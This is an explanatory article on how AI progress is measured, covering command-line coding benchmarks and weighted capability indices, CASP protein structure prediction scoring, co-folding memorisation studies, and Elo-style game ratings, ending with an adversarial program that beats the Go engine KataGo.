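# Externally adjudicated benchmarks and weighted capability indices as measures of AI progress

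## Results settled by the world and scores made by weighting

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. Developers use benchmarks to compare their models with rival and earlier models, and most numerical claims about AI progress are based on these scores. Some scores leave little to opinion because they depend on outcomes such as whether a program runs or a game is won. Others combine many tests into a single figure, so someone has to decide, or a statistical model estimate, how much each test counts. The same model can rank very differently on the two kinds of score.

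In November 2026, a benchmark and a weighted index ranked AI models differently. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives a model 66 jobs, in fields from software to security and science, to do by typing commands at a computer's command line. Automatic tests then check whether each job is done. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their makers, lists the results in *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, came first with 67.2 percent, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 65.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1. The company also publishes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0. The Kimi model scored 46 points on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists 57 points for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already followed with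 a newer release.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts for 10 percent of the index, so a lead there moves the total very little. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the model by the Chinese technology site IT之家, includes a comparison table in which Kimi K3.1 Pro is 7.5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0. (The table is apparently Moonshot's own, since several of its rows are internal Kimi tests.) In the same table, the Kimi model is 26.4 points behind on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard academic questions that also counts for 10 percent of the index. Together, these two tests would put the Kimi model almost two index points behind GPT-6 Astra.

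### Who settles a result, and how results are combined

An externally adjudicated benchmark is a test on which something outside the tester's judgement fixes the result, such as a program's execution, a game's rules, a laboratory measurement or a later event. A weighted index is a single score that combines several benchmark scores, its components, each counting for a set or fitted share. With component scores s₁, s₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to 1, the simplest kind is

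I = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

A benchmark can be both externally adjudicated and weighted, because external adjudication concerns who settles each result and weighting concerns how the results are combined afterwards. A weighted index could consist entirely of externally adjudicated components, and a single unweighted test can rest entirely on opinion.

A result can be settled by one of four kinds of judge. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the judge is the world or, more exactly, an automated check: a test suite runs on the model's output, and the attempt passes or fails. The same tests apply to every model, although a person chose what they check. A task's writer needs to know how to recognise success, but not necessarily how to achieve it, so the check can pass a solution the writer never thought of. The check can also be faulty. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, audited an earlier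 version, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. It describes overly specific instructions, checks that are not specific enough, and software environments that drift after release as outside packages change.

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, is graded by matching answers to a key written by the test's creators. This takes little effort and is repeatable, but the score's accuracy depends on the key. Artificial Analysis reports that experts with doctorates answer 65 percent of these questions correctly. Some of the remaining 35 percent must be the experts' mistakes and some may be mistakes in the key, but the score alone cannot distinguish them. An answer that is better than the one in the key also receives no credit.

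Agent Arena ranks models on real users' tasks, mostly from human judgments. Older arenas show users two anonymous answers and have them vote. According to IT之家, Agent Arena instead looks at whether users confirm that a task is finished, praise the model, complain or correct it during long working sessions. It also counts failed commands, which are a machine check rather than a human judgment.

The remaining judge is a language model. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks with questions about long professional documents, 4,592 pages in all, and a language model grades the answers against 1,275 written criteria. An answer counts only if it meets all of its criteria. Paying people to grade each new release this way would be too expensive. But a model may prefer work that resembles its own, so Artificial Analysis uses panels of three models from three different companies to judge AA-Briefcase, its test of multi-week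 office projects.

The table cross-tabulates the two questions. Its right-hand column sorts the nine components of Intelligence Index 5.0.1 by the kind of judge Artificial Analysis lists for each. The components not yet described are Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks at the command line), AutomationBench-AA (office tasks across simulated business applications), CritPt v2 (research-level physics), AA-Omniscience (factual recall, with a penalty for made-up answers) and FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real open-source software).

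| Who settles each result | A test reported alone | Share of a weighted index |
|---|---|---|
| The world or a machine check | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 30%: Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, AutomationBench-AA |
| An answer key | GPQA Diamond | 35%: AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 |
| Human raters | Agent Arena | 0% |
| A language model | GDP.pdf | 20%: AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| A machine check plus a language model | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15%: FrontierCode 2.0 |

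The sorting is slightly imprecise. On HLE-Diamond, the answer key fixes the right answer, but a language model judges whether a reply matches it. FrontierCode 2.0 has its own row because a model's code must pass tests and then meet a rubric applied by a language-model judge. Still, at least 30 percent of this index comes from externally adjudicated tests, so it would be wrong to call the whole index "subjective" because people chose the weights.

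### What a claim about progress needs from a scale

If two pupils score 6 and 4 on a ten-question maths test, the marks are decent evidence that the first pupil is better at maths, but no evidence that she is 50% better. Suppose the questions run from easy to hard, and each pupil solved every question up to some point and none after it. The pupils then differ only on questions 5 and 6. If the teacher replaces the last four questions, which neither pupil could solve, with four exactly as hard as question 6, the first pupil gets 10 and the second still gets 4. The gap grows from two marks to six, although neither pupil's ability has changed.

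Suppose a pupil takes the test three years in a row and solves the first two questions, then the first four, then the first six. Her marks on the original paper are 2, 4 and 6, which looks like steady progress, but on the revised paper they are 2, 4 and 10, so her progress seems to speed up sharply in the third year.

Both papers put her three years in the right order. An ordinal scale does that much: it shows which of two things is greater but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. A claim that one model is better than another needs only order. Claims that progress is getting faster, or slowing, or that the latest jump was bigger than the one before, compare one difference with another, and so they need equal intervals. ("Twice as good" asks for still more, a true zero.)

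External adjudication does not ensure that equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability. On Terminal-Bench, a test suite determines whether a model passed a task, but not how large a step in ability the task represents, which depends on what other tasks the makers happened to collect. Revising the tasks can also change scores without any change in ability. After an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, Buchanan and colleagues repaired the faulty tasks and released version 2.1, on which the scores of 19 agents (models plus the software that lets them act) rose by up to 12 percentage points. The order of the agents barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions, where 1 would mean an identical order. Anyone who compared an old model's score on 2.0 with a new model's score on 2.1 would have mistaken some of the effect of the repairs for progress.

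The order of the models is more reliable than the amounts by which they differ, but it is also uncertain. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times, so the Kimi model's 67.2 percent equals 133 successes in 198 attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon had 129 and GPT-6.2 Astra 127, so the Kimi model leads by only four attempts. In the table that IT之家 printed, Claude Opus 5.5, from the American developer Anthropic, beats Kimi K3.1 Pro by 66.4 to 65.7, although it is not in Artificial Analysis' top three. These results support placing the Kimi model in the leading group on this test, but which model comes first is close to chance.

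A weighted average depends more than a single test does on equal score gaps representing equal differences in ability, because it adds points from different tests as if they were the same unit. A ten-point gain on either Terminal-Bench 4.0 or HLE-Diamond raises the Intelligence Index by exactly one point, whether or not the two gains reflect comparable improvements in ability. One component, AA-Briefcase, yields an Elo rating fitted to wins and losses instead of a percentage, and Artificial Analysis converts it by treating 500 as zero and 2,500 as full marks. If that range were narrower, the same gap between two models would count for more, even though the component's weight would still be 15 percent.

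A model's score can also change because the index itself is revised. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 points in September 2026, when Artificial Analysis announced version 4.3, and 57 in late November, after the move to version 5. Most of that increase probably comes from the changes to the index. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, who uses the index's components to profile models, stores the date of his data with the scores because Artificial Analysis revises both the mix of tests and the results of individual models.

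### Four things that can go wrong with any test

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. The six models in the table from IT之家 all score between 91.7 and 96.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, but their scores on HLE-Diamond range from 21.6 to 65.8 percent. Terminal-Bench's makers removed saturated tasks when they assembled version 4.0.

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers appear in a model's training data, so the model may recall answers it should have to work out. Keeping questions private helps prevent this, and Artificial Analysis uses 657 private tasks for AutomationBench-AA. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, instead uses new problems collected continually from coding contests.

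The harness is the software around a model during a test, which supplies its tools, memory and limits. A Terminal-Bench score measures a model and its harness together, and the research institute Epoch AI lists only the best combination it has for each model. Tools can change which model scores higher on Humanity's Last Exam, the 2,500-question test from which HLE-Diamond is derived. According to figures in IT之家, GPT-6 Astra scores 53.6 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 42.6 without tools, but with tools they score 57.2 and 58.8. Computing resources can also decide a result. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's makers first ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than they should need, then set limits high enough not to affect the scores.

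Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. It is the hardest of the four to check, since a test can run flawlessly and still measure something narrower than its label suggests. The table in IT之家 lists both Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE under "Coding", yet DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranks first of the six models on DeepSWE (77.0) and fifth on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (42.3). At least one of the tests must be measuring something other than general coding ability, and very likely both are. External adjudication doesn't solve this problem, because a test suite can show that a program works but not what kind of skill it took to write it.

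### Why people want a single number at all

Measuring progress over several years requires joining several benchmarks, even if one would prefer to keep them separate, because each one is useful only for a short time. Models from three years ago would have scored close to zero on a test hard enough to separate this year's leading models, and the tests that suited those older models are now saturated.

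Many scores are also missing. Artificial Analysis alone lists about forty evaluations, and few models have been through all of them. Even the table in IT之家, which is meant for comparing models, has no score for GLM-5.3 in 15 of its 47 rows. Averaging only the available scores would be misleading, because leaving out the hard tests could raise a model's rank.

Artificial Analysis avoids gaps in the scores by running the same nine tests under the same conditions on the models it ranks, then combines the results using weights it chose. It acknowledges that the index has limitations and may not suit every use, but calls it a more useful synthesis "than any other metric in existence today". That may well be true for a buyer with a mixed workload and no time to read nine leaderboards, but it doesn't settle whether the index has equal intervals. The alternative is to accept the gaps and fit a model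 from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from the scores. This can place two AI models on one scale even if they haven't taken the same tests.

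## Protein structure prediction: scores checked against experiments

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Reading a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, is cheap, but measuring its shape is expensive. A laboratory may spend months growing crystals of the protein and working out from scattered X-rays where each atom sits. Biologists have therefore wanted for decades to compute the shape from the sequence. This problem is an unusually clean test for AI because a laboratory can measure the right answer.

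Researchers at first mostly tested their methods on structures that other scientists had already published. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that even careful tests of this kind risk biasing the predictions towards the known results. This is much the same problem as contamination in today's language models. The field responded with the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994 using unpublished structures.

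### How a round works

Scientists who are about to solve or publish a structure offer it to CASP as a target. They agree to keep it out of papers, preprints, talks and the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, until the teams have finished. The organisers publish only the protein's sequence. Teams submit up to five predicted structures per target, and the organisers compare these with the measured coordinates once the laboratories deliver them. Independent assessors then analyse the results, and the rules for the seventeenth round bar them from competing in the parts of the contest they judge (CASP, 2026). *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* explains that the test is blind on both sides, because the assessors also don't know which team made which prediction.

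The test is only meaningful if the secrecy holds. In slides about the 2024 round, CASP16, the organiser Andriy Kryshtafovych lists two targets that CASP cancelled because preprints had made them public. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, count 110 research groups from 22 countries, 101 targets and over 128,000 submissions in that round.

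Blind prediction rules out contamination from memorised answers, because the target's coordinates were not public when developers trained the program. The training data may still have included a protein closely related to the target.

### The score, and what its cut-offs reward

The best-known CASP score is GDT_TS (global distance test, total score). Software lays the predicted chain over the measured one and checks how far each residue, meaning each amino acid in the chain, lies from its measured position. The distances are in ångströms. One ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, a little less than the length of a typical bond between two carbon atoms. If P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on, then, in the form that *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives,

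GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Suppose a prediction puts 60 percent of the residues within 1 ångström, 80 percent within 2, 90 percent within 4 and 98 percent within 8. Its score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 98) / 4 = 82.

The percentages overlap, because a residue within 1 ångström is also within 2, 4 and 8. A residue therefore earns full credit within 1 ångström, three quarters within 2, half within 4, a quarter within 8 and none beyond that. Nothing in biology requires this schedule. A rival prediction that gets most of the chain almost perfect but puts one end far out of place might have percentages of 75, 78, 80 and 83. It would score 79 and lose. If CASP had left out the 8-ångström cut-off and averaged the other three, the rival would win by 77.7 to 76.7. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of cut-offs, even though every distance is measured against the experimental structure.

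### From AlphaFold to the limit of the measurements

The first version of AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, won the thirteenth round of CASP in 2018, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. According to CASP, that was also the first round in which teams computed the folds (overall shapes) of most proteins correctly. AlphaFold 2 brought a much larger improvement in 2020. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports accuracy of up to 60 percent for earlier systems, including the first AlphaFold, and almost 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. "Accuracy" is a loose term here, but the jump is consistent with the official scores. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found a median GDT_TS above 90 for the closest prediction from any team on each single-chain target in 2020. The Decoder reports that AlphaFold 2 alone matched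 experimental accuracy on 70 of nearly 100 sequences. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

No group stood out in the next round, in 2022, and Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues (2023), in *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, found that most of the best groups used AlphaFold 2 in some way. Single-chain scores rose only a little that year and hardly at all in 2024, although AlphaFold 3 had come out in time for teams to use it. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, report that at least one prediction had the right fold for every single-chain target in 2024.

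Measured structures contain errors, so even a perfect prediction would not score 100 against them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that most single-chain predictions now agree with experiment about as well as the experiments allow, so the flat line should not be read as a failure of the methods. Some direct evidence comes from 2024, when an assessor compared predictions and measured structures with the raw microscope data and could suggest possible corrections to three of the measured structures. Yuan and colleagues also found lower agreement on targets whose measured structures break more of the known rules of protein chemistry, so some low scores may reflect errors in the measured structures rather than in the predictions.

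Some progress continued that the median doesn't show. On single chains in 2024, AlphaFold 3 had the same median score as ColabFold, a public server that runs AlphaFold 2. But ColabFold's average was lower because it scored more than ten points below AlphaFold 3 on seven targets. For a biologist who needs one particular protein, avoiding a bad failure may well matter more than gaining another point on an already good prediction.

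CASP17 ended its prediction season in September 2026 and presented its results in Rome at the end of November. In an early report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single chains and complexes of antibodies with their targets. The supercomputing centre supplied the news, and the article gives ranks but no accuracy figures. A team can place first whether or not accuracy has improved since 2024, so the ranks do not show whether the plateau has ended.

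### Choices that remain in a test settled by measurement

CASP can only use structures that someone has just solved, so its targets depend on what laboratories choose to study. In sixteen rounds it collected about 1,300 targets, and some kinds of molecule are rare among them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that predictions for membrane proteins are now as good as for other proteins, but they had only 15 scored units of that kind from three rounds. The organisers also select targets for difficulty. Their 2026 call for targets included a rule of thumb that a protein AlphaFold 3 already models well is probably not hard enough for CASP. This is a sensible way to push the field forward, but it means the 2026 average is not directly comparable with those of earlier years. Where possible, the assessors apply the previous round's scoring criteria as well as any new ones, which keeps the scoring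 consistent even though the targets change.

Assessors also decide how to divide a protein, because many long chains consist of several compact parts, or domains. Yuan and colleagues scored neighbouring domains as one unit if most groups had predicted their relative position correctly, and separately if not. This is defensible because all but two of the joints at which assessors cut in 2024 were probably flexible, and a flexible joint has no single correct position. But it makes the single-chain score depend partly on how well the groups did, since the score leaves out relative positions that most of them got wrong.

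Protein size also affects scores. Kryshtafovych and colleagues list 21 units on which even the best prediction scored below 90, and only three come from proteins with fewer than 500 residues. Large proteins may be harder to predict, but the same mistake also lowers their GDT_TS more. If a prediction bends a chain by 5 degrees too much at one point, a residue 20 ångströms from the bend moves by less than 2 ångströms, while one 100 ångströms away moves by almost 9 and receives no credit.

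Ranking the teams takes a formula on top of all this. Yuan and colleagues used nine measures of quality. For each measure they converted a team's result on a target into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it beats the average, and combined the nine as

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃)/6 + (z₄ + z₅)/8 + (z₆ + z₇ + z₈ + z₉)/16

The first three are a stricter variant of GDT_TS, how well a team estimated its own errors, and how much the prediction would help a crystallographer solve the structure. The assessors then added up the results, counting each target equally. They acknowledge that the weights reflect precedent and their own judgement.

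In practice these weights matter little. Setting any one of them to zero left the leading groups mostly the same, because most of the measures rise and fall together (weights matter much more when the components of a score give different rankings). The exception was a measure of physical plausibility, which hardly correlates with closeness to the experiment, so a high weight on it would have changed the ranking considerably.

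The treatment of failures could matter more. Yuan and colleagues counted any z-score below −2, and any missing prediction, as −2. Another common CASP practice is to count everything below 0 as 0. If a cautious team scores +0.5 on each of ten targets and a daring team scores +2 on five and −2 on the other five, the first rule gives the cautious team 5 points and the daring team 0, while the second gives them 5 and 10. Both rules are defensible. The second suits someone who can run ten programs and pick the best result, and the first suits someone who will rely on a single program.

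Z-scores are useful for ranking teams within a round, but they can't measure progress between rounds because they only compare teams with each other. If every team improved by the same amount, their z-scores would not change.

Lastly, an experiment measures the shape of a protein in one particular sample, which is not always what a biologist wants to know. Proteins move, and a measured structure usually records only one of their several shapes. For one target from 2024, most predictions showed a helix where the experiment found a flexible loop, and they scored badly, but Yuan and colleagues think the helix might be a real alternative shape that the experiment did not capture. Another target was a piece that a laboratory had cut from a longer viral protein. The cut seems to have made the piece fold differently, and most programs predicted the shape it would have had in the whole protein.

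### What stayed hard while the headline went flat

The single-chain score covers only one part of protein structure prediction, and after 2020 nearly all the room for improvement lay in the other parts. People who knew only that score could wrongly conclude that protein structure was solved or that AI progress in the field had stopped. CASP responded by changing its categories for 2022. *New prediction categories in CASP15* describes how it discontinued three and added four, including RNA, small molecules bound to proteins, and molecules with several shapes.

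Most proteins work in complexes with others. The accuracy of predicted complexes rose greatly between 2020 and 2022, as accuracy for single chains was levelling off. By 2024 the median score for contacts between the proteins in a complex was around 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, though some of the latest gain may come from easier targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues see room for further improvement, and *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy.

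The structures of antibodies bound to other molecules are especially difficult to predict. Programs like AlphaFold get much of their information from evolution, because two positions that change together across many species probably touch. An antibody and the molecule it binds have no such shared history. The most successful group in 2024 combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method and still did poorly on three of eight prediction targets.

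Predictions were worse for RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds. The 2024 round had 42 RNA targets. Almost all predictions were poor when there was no related structure to copy from, and deep learning did no better than traditional methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say the most likely reason is a shortage of training data, since the Protein Data Bank holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. If so, AlphaFold's success may owe as much to decades of laboratory work on proteins as to the algorithms.

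Most methods also failed on molecules that change shape. Of ten targets with several distinct shapes in 2024, the assessors counted five as partial successes, and predictors reached high accuracy on a previously unknown shape in only one case. Such targets are also hard to score. The laboratory had found two shapes for one piece of HIV's RNA, and the closest prediction lay between them. That prediction may be wrong, or it may show an unobserved intermediate stage.

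The results for drug-like molecules were mixed and depend heavily on the threshold for success. AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran as a control, beat every participating group, with a median error just over 1 ångström. Computational chemists usually count errors below 2.5 ångströms as a success. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that a chemist choosing the next compound to make would accept that threshold. They suggest 1 ångström, by which about half of AlphaFold 3's predictions would fail. Predictions of how strongly each molecule binds were much less accurate. Their rank correlation with the measured strengths (Kendall's τ) was 0.42, which means they put about 71 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Drug companies had supplied most of the data, and 189 of the 228 complexes in their four sets involved the same protein, autotaxin. Pooled results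 therefore largely reflect performance on autotaxin and are weaker evidence about drug design in general.

### New by date, but familiar in kind

A ligand is a small molecule that binds to a protein. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs predict the structure of a protein and its ligand together, which is called co-folding. In *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) asked whether such programs have learned general rules of binding or mostly reproduce examples from their training data. Two of the four authors also work on CASP, one as an organiser and the other as the ligand assessor for 2026.

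The Runs N' Poses benchmark has 2,600 high-resolution protein–ligand structures, all released after the tested programs' training data ends. They are sorted by how closely the pocket and the ligand's position in it resemble something in the training data. The accuracy of AlphaFold 3, Protenix, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 fell significantly as this similarity fell. Apheris, a company with a commercial interest in such software, reports on its page *Co-Folding AI* that the success rate dropped almost in a straight line, to about 20 percent for the least familiar cases. A prediction counted as a success if the ligand was within 2 ångströms of its measured position on average and its contacts with the protein scored above 0.8 out of 1.

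Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* lists how many structures are in each group after removing ligands that are very common in the training data. Of the 2,073 structures that remain, 1,169 have a similarity above 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, and only 76 are below 20. A success rate of 20 percent among 76 structures is about 15 successes, with a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the steady decline across the groups is better evidence than the lowest figure. An average over the whole set would be misleading because it would mainly reflect results on the fairly familiar structures, which make up more than half of the set, even though every structure is "new" by date.

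Memorisation of some kind seems to me a better explanation for the decline than any inherent difficulty of unfamiliar complexes, though probably not the only one. The decline alone doesn't prove memorisation, because unfamiliar complexes could be harder for some other reason, such as floppier ligands. But according to a review of the study on PREreview, a site for open comments on preprints, accuracy falls even when the ligand sits only slightly differently from its counterpart in the training data. It's hard to see why such small differences would make a complex much more difficult in itself.

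*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes*, the nearest thing to a reply, tested co-folding on hundreds of ligands of one viral protein, Mac1, and checked whether success depended on similarity to ligands in the training data. Its reviewers accept that this addresses the worry about memorisation, and they say co-folding predicted ligand positions better than docking, an older computational technique for fitting a ligand into a pocket. They also note that co-folding missed rare changes in the protein's shape. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because all the Mac1 ligands bind to the same protein, whereas Runs N' Poses also varies the pocket. Morehead and Cheng (2024) had found a similar pattern with another benchmark, PoseBench. Co-folding generally beat docking, but AlphaFold 3 struggled when a ligand bound in a new way.

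### What CASP measures well

CASP's record covers specialised software rather than AI in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports that general-purpose models can now design new proteins but calls predicting a complete structure a clear weakness. Predictions can be graded by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, with scores above 0.5 indicating the right fold. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* gives average TM-scores of 0.26 for GPT-6.2, 0.38 for OpenAI's best internal model and 0.93 for the specialised program ESMFold2. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that general-purpose coding agents predict structures reasonably well when they can consult databases of known proteins, and much worse when they can't.

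For the software it does cover, CASP is good at detecting large changes. The 2020 jump appeared in predictions made before the answers were public, on proteins that many unconnected laboratories had chosen, and no reasonable change to the cut-offs would remove it. The underlying errors are also distances, so they have a meaning outside the contest. An error of 1 ångström is half as large as one of 2, and both can be compared with the uncertainty of the experiment. CASP can therefore show when a prediction is accurate enough to replace a measurement, whereas most AI benchmarks can show only that one model beat another.

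It can also check whether a program's stated confidence is reliable, which matters to anyone who has a prediction but no experimental result. In 2024, CASP gave teams about 8,000 candidate structures for each protein and asked them to pick the most accurate. On the 24 single chains where the candidates differed substantially, the candidate that AlphaFold 2 had rated highest scored a median of about 0.02 points below the best one, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1.

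## Games: scores settled by who wins

Single-chain protein prediction reached a ceiling set by experimental errors. The ceiling is much higher in games. The rules decide who won, so no answer key is needed, and the test gets harder as opponents improve. But a win means little without knowing how strong the opponent was. Rating systems try to account for this, and the best known is Elo, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess.

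### What a rating predicts

An Elo rating is a number fitted to wins and losses, so that the gap between two players gives the odds of each winning. If player A has the rating S_A and player B has S_B, then

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64 percent, of the games. If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1, so A should win 1/1.1 of the games, which is odds of ten to one.

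After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (result − P), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is the player's probability of winning that the formula gave beforehand, and K is a constant, usually 16 or 32. With K = 32, a player rated 100 points above their opponent gains 11.5 points for winning and loses 20.5 for losing.

The Bradley-Terry model underlies the formula. It gives each player a positive strength π and sets

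P(A wins) = π_A/(π_A + π_B)

so the odds are simply π_A to π_B. An Elo rating is 400 times the logarithm (base 10) of this strength, plus an arbitrary constant, and doubling a player's strength adds about 120 points. The model also predicts games that nobody has played. If A has odds of two to one against B, and B has three to one against C, then A should have six to one against C. Item response theory uses almost the same equation, with a test question in place of an opponent.

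Bradley-Terry strengths can be fitted to all the games at once, whereas Elo's updates depend on the order of the games and on K. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a study in which Elo rankings depended heavily on how users configured the system. Bradley-Terry could be accurate, but only when comparisons were spread evenly across the models. The most consistent method was Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

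### A real scale, but only for winning

Unlike most benchmark scores, Bradley-Terry strengths have a true zero and a meaningful unit. A player of strength zero always loses, and a player who becomes twice as strong doubles their odds of winning against every opponent. "Twice as strong" therefore describes a player's odds of winning accurately, but it is a much worse description of their skill.

The best chess engines essentially never lose to a human. If they never did, no finite rating gap would fit the results, yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess. A large part of their advantage is that a strong player usually has to make a clear mistake to lose, and humans eventually make one, though engines also find moves that humans miss.

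Two top engines that play each other from the normal starting position mostly draw. If one wins 2 games out of 100 and draws the rest, it scores 51 percent, counting a draw as half a win, which corresponds to a lead of 7 Elo points. Engine tournaments reduce the number of draws by starting games from openings that already favour one side. If the same engine then wins 30 games, draws 60 and loses 10, it scores 60 percent and leads by 70 points, ten times as much as before, although neither engine has changed.

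Neither figure is clearly the better measure. Unbalanced openings reveal real differences in attack and defence, but in positions that neither engine would have allowed from the normal start. Games also differ in how much luck affects the result. The better player loses more often in poker than in chess, so a 100-point lead may reflect a larger difference in skill in poker than in chess.

### Ratings depend on who else is playing

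The prediction about A and C works only if strength is transitive, meaning that when A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is an exception. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that rock, paper and scissors all get the same Elo rating, which predicts an even match between any two of them, although one always beats the other.

They also show that extra copies of a player distort the ratings. Suppose a tournament has one paper, one scissors and two identical rocks, and each plays all the others equally often. Paper beats two of its three opponents and scissors beats only one. The ratings that fit these results put paper about 180 points above scissors, and the formula gives paper a 74 percent chance of beating scissors, although it always loses to scissors. The rating gap is entirely due to the second rock.

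A similar cycle occurred among real Go programs. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted ratings to seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. An AlphaGo version with a value network, which estimates who is winning, beat a version with a policy network, which proposes moves, in 70 percent of games. The policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60 percent of games. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings. An extended rating, which gives each player a few extra numbers for its style, predicted all three winners, but it no longer provides a single number by which to rank the players.

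Kaggle Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and Kaggle launched in August 2025, rates language models by having them play each other. Its first game was chess, with the moves in text and no tools. OpenAI's o3 won a short exhibition tournament, but the ranking comes from a much longer contest in which every model plays every other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised over a hundred matches between each pair, while the organisers' statement in Chessdom, a chess news site, gives more than 40 for the text-only list. The number of games matters because luck can separate equal players. If two equal players play 40 games without draws, the measured gap between them will be within about 110 Elo points 95 percent of the time. With 100 games, it will be within about 70. Each model's games against the rest of the field reduce the uncertainty further.

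*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported in February that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top chess ratings. They also led in the newly added Werewolf, in which players talk to find the hidden "werewolves" among them. Game Arena added poker at the same time. Google has an interest in these results, but the rules of chess limit how much that interest can affect the chess ratings.

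Such a list can't show how well the models play chess, because ratings from a pool of language models measure only their strength relative to each other. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a table on a small independent site, addresses this by including engines whose ratings stay fixed. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first among language models with 2,243 points, and Gemini models took the top nine places, which is consistent with Google's lead on Kaggle. The individual ratings are much less certain. Gemini 4 Carbon had played only 13 games at that setting, and its 95 percent interval ran from 2,038 to 2,449.

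The fixed engines help to compare older results with newer ones. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models in over 800 games and found that none could beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays like a human amateur. In the newer table, 20 entries are rated above Maia-1100, with each reasoning setting of a model counted as a separate entry. Language models have probably passed that level since then, although the two tests used different rules of play.

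Chess strength is also a poor proxy for general ability. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, is rated 1,643 in the same table. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released almost three years later, is rated 1,587 at its best setting. The intervals overlap, so the older model may not be better at chess, but hardly anyone would prefer it for other work.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

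Some researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, since good players have fewer weaknesses for a specialist to exploit. Cycles would then matter less among very strong players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this idea on KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download.

KataGo learned mostly by playing itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversary program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it couldn't see the network's weights. It won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

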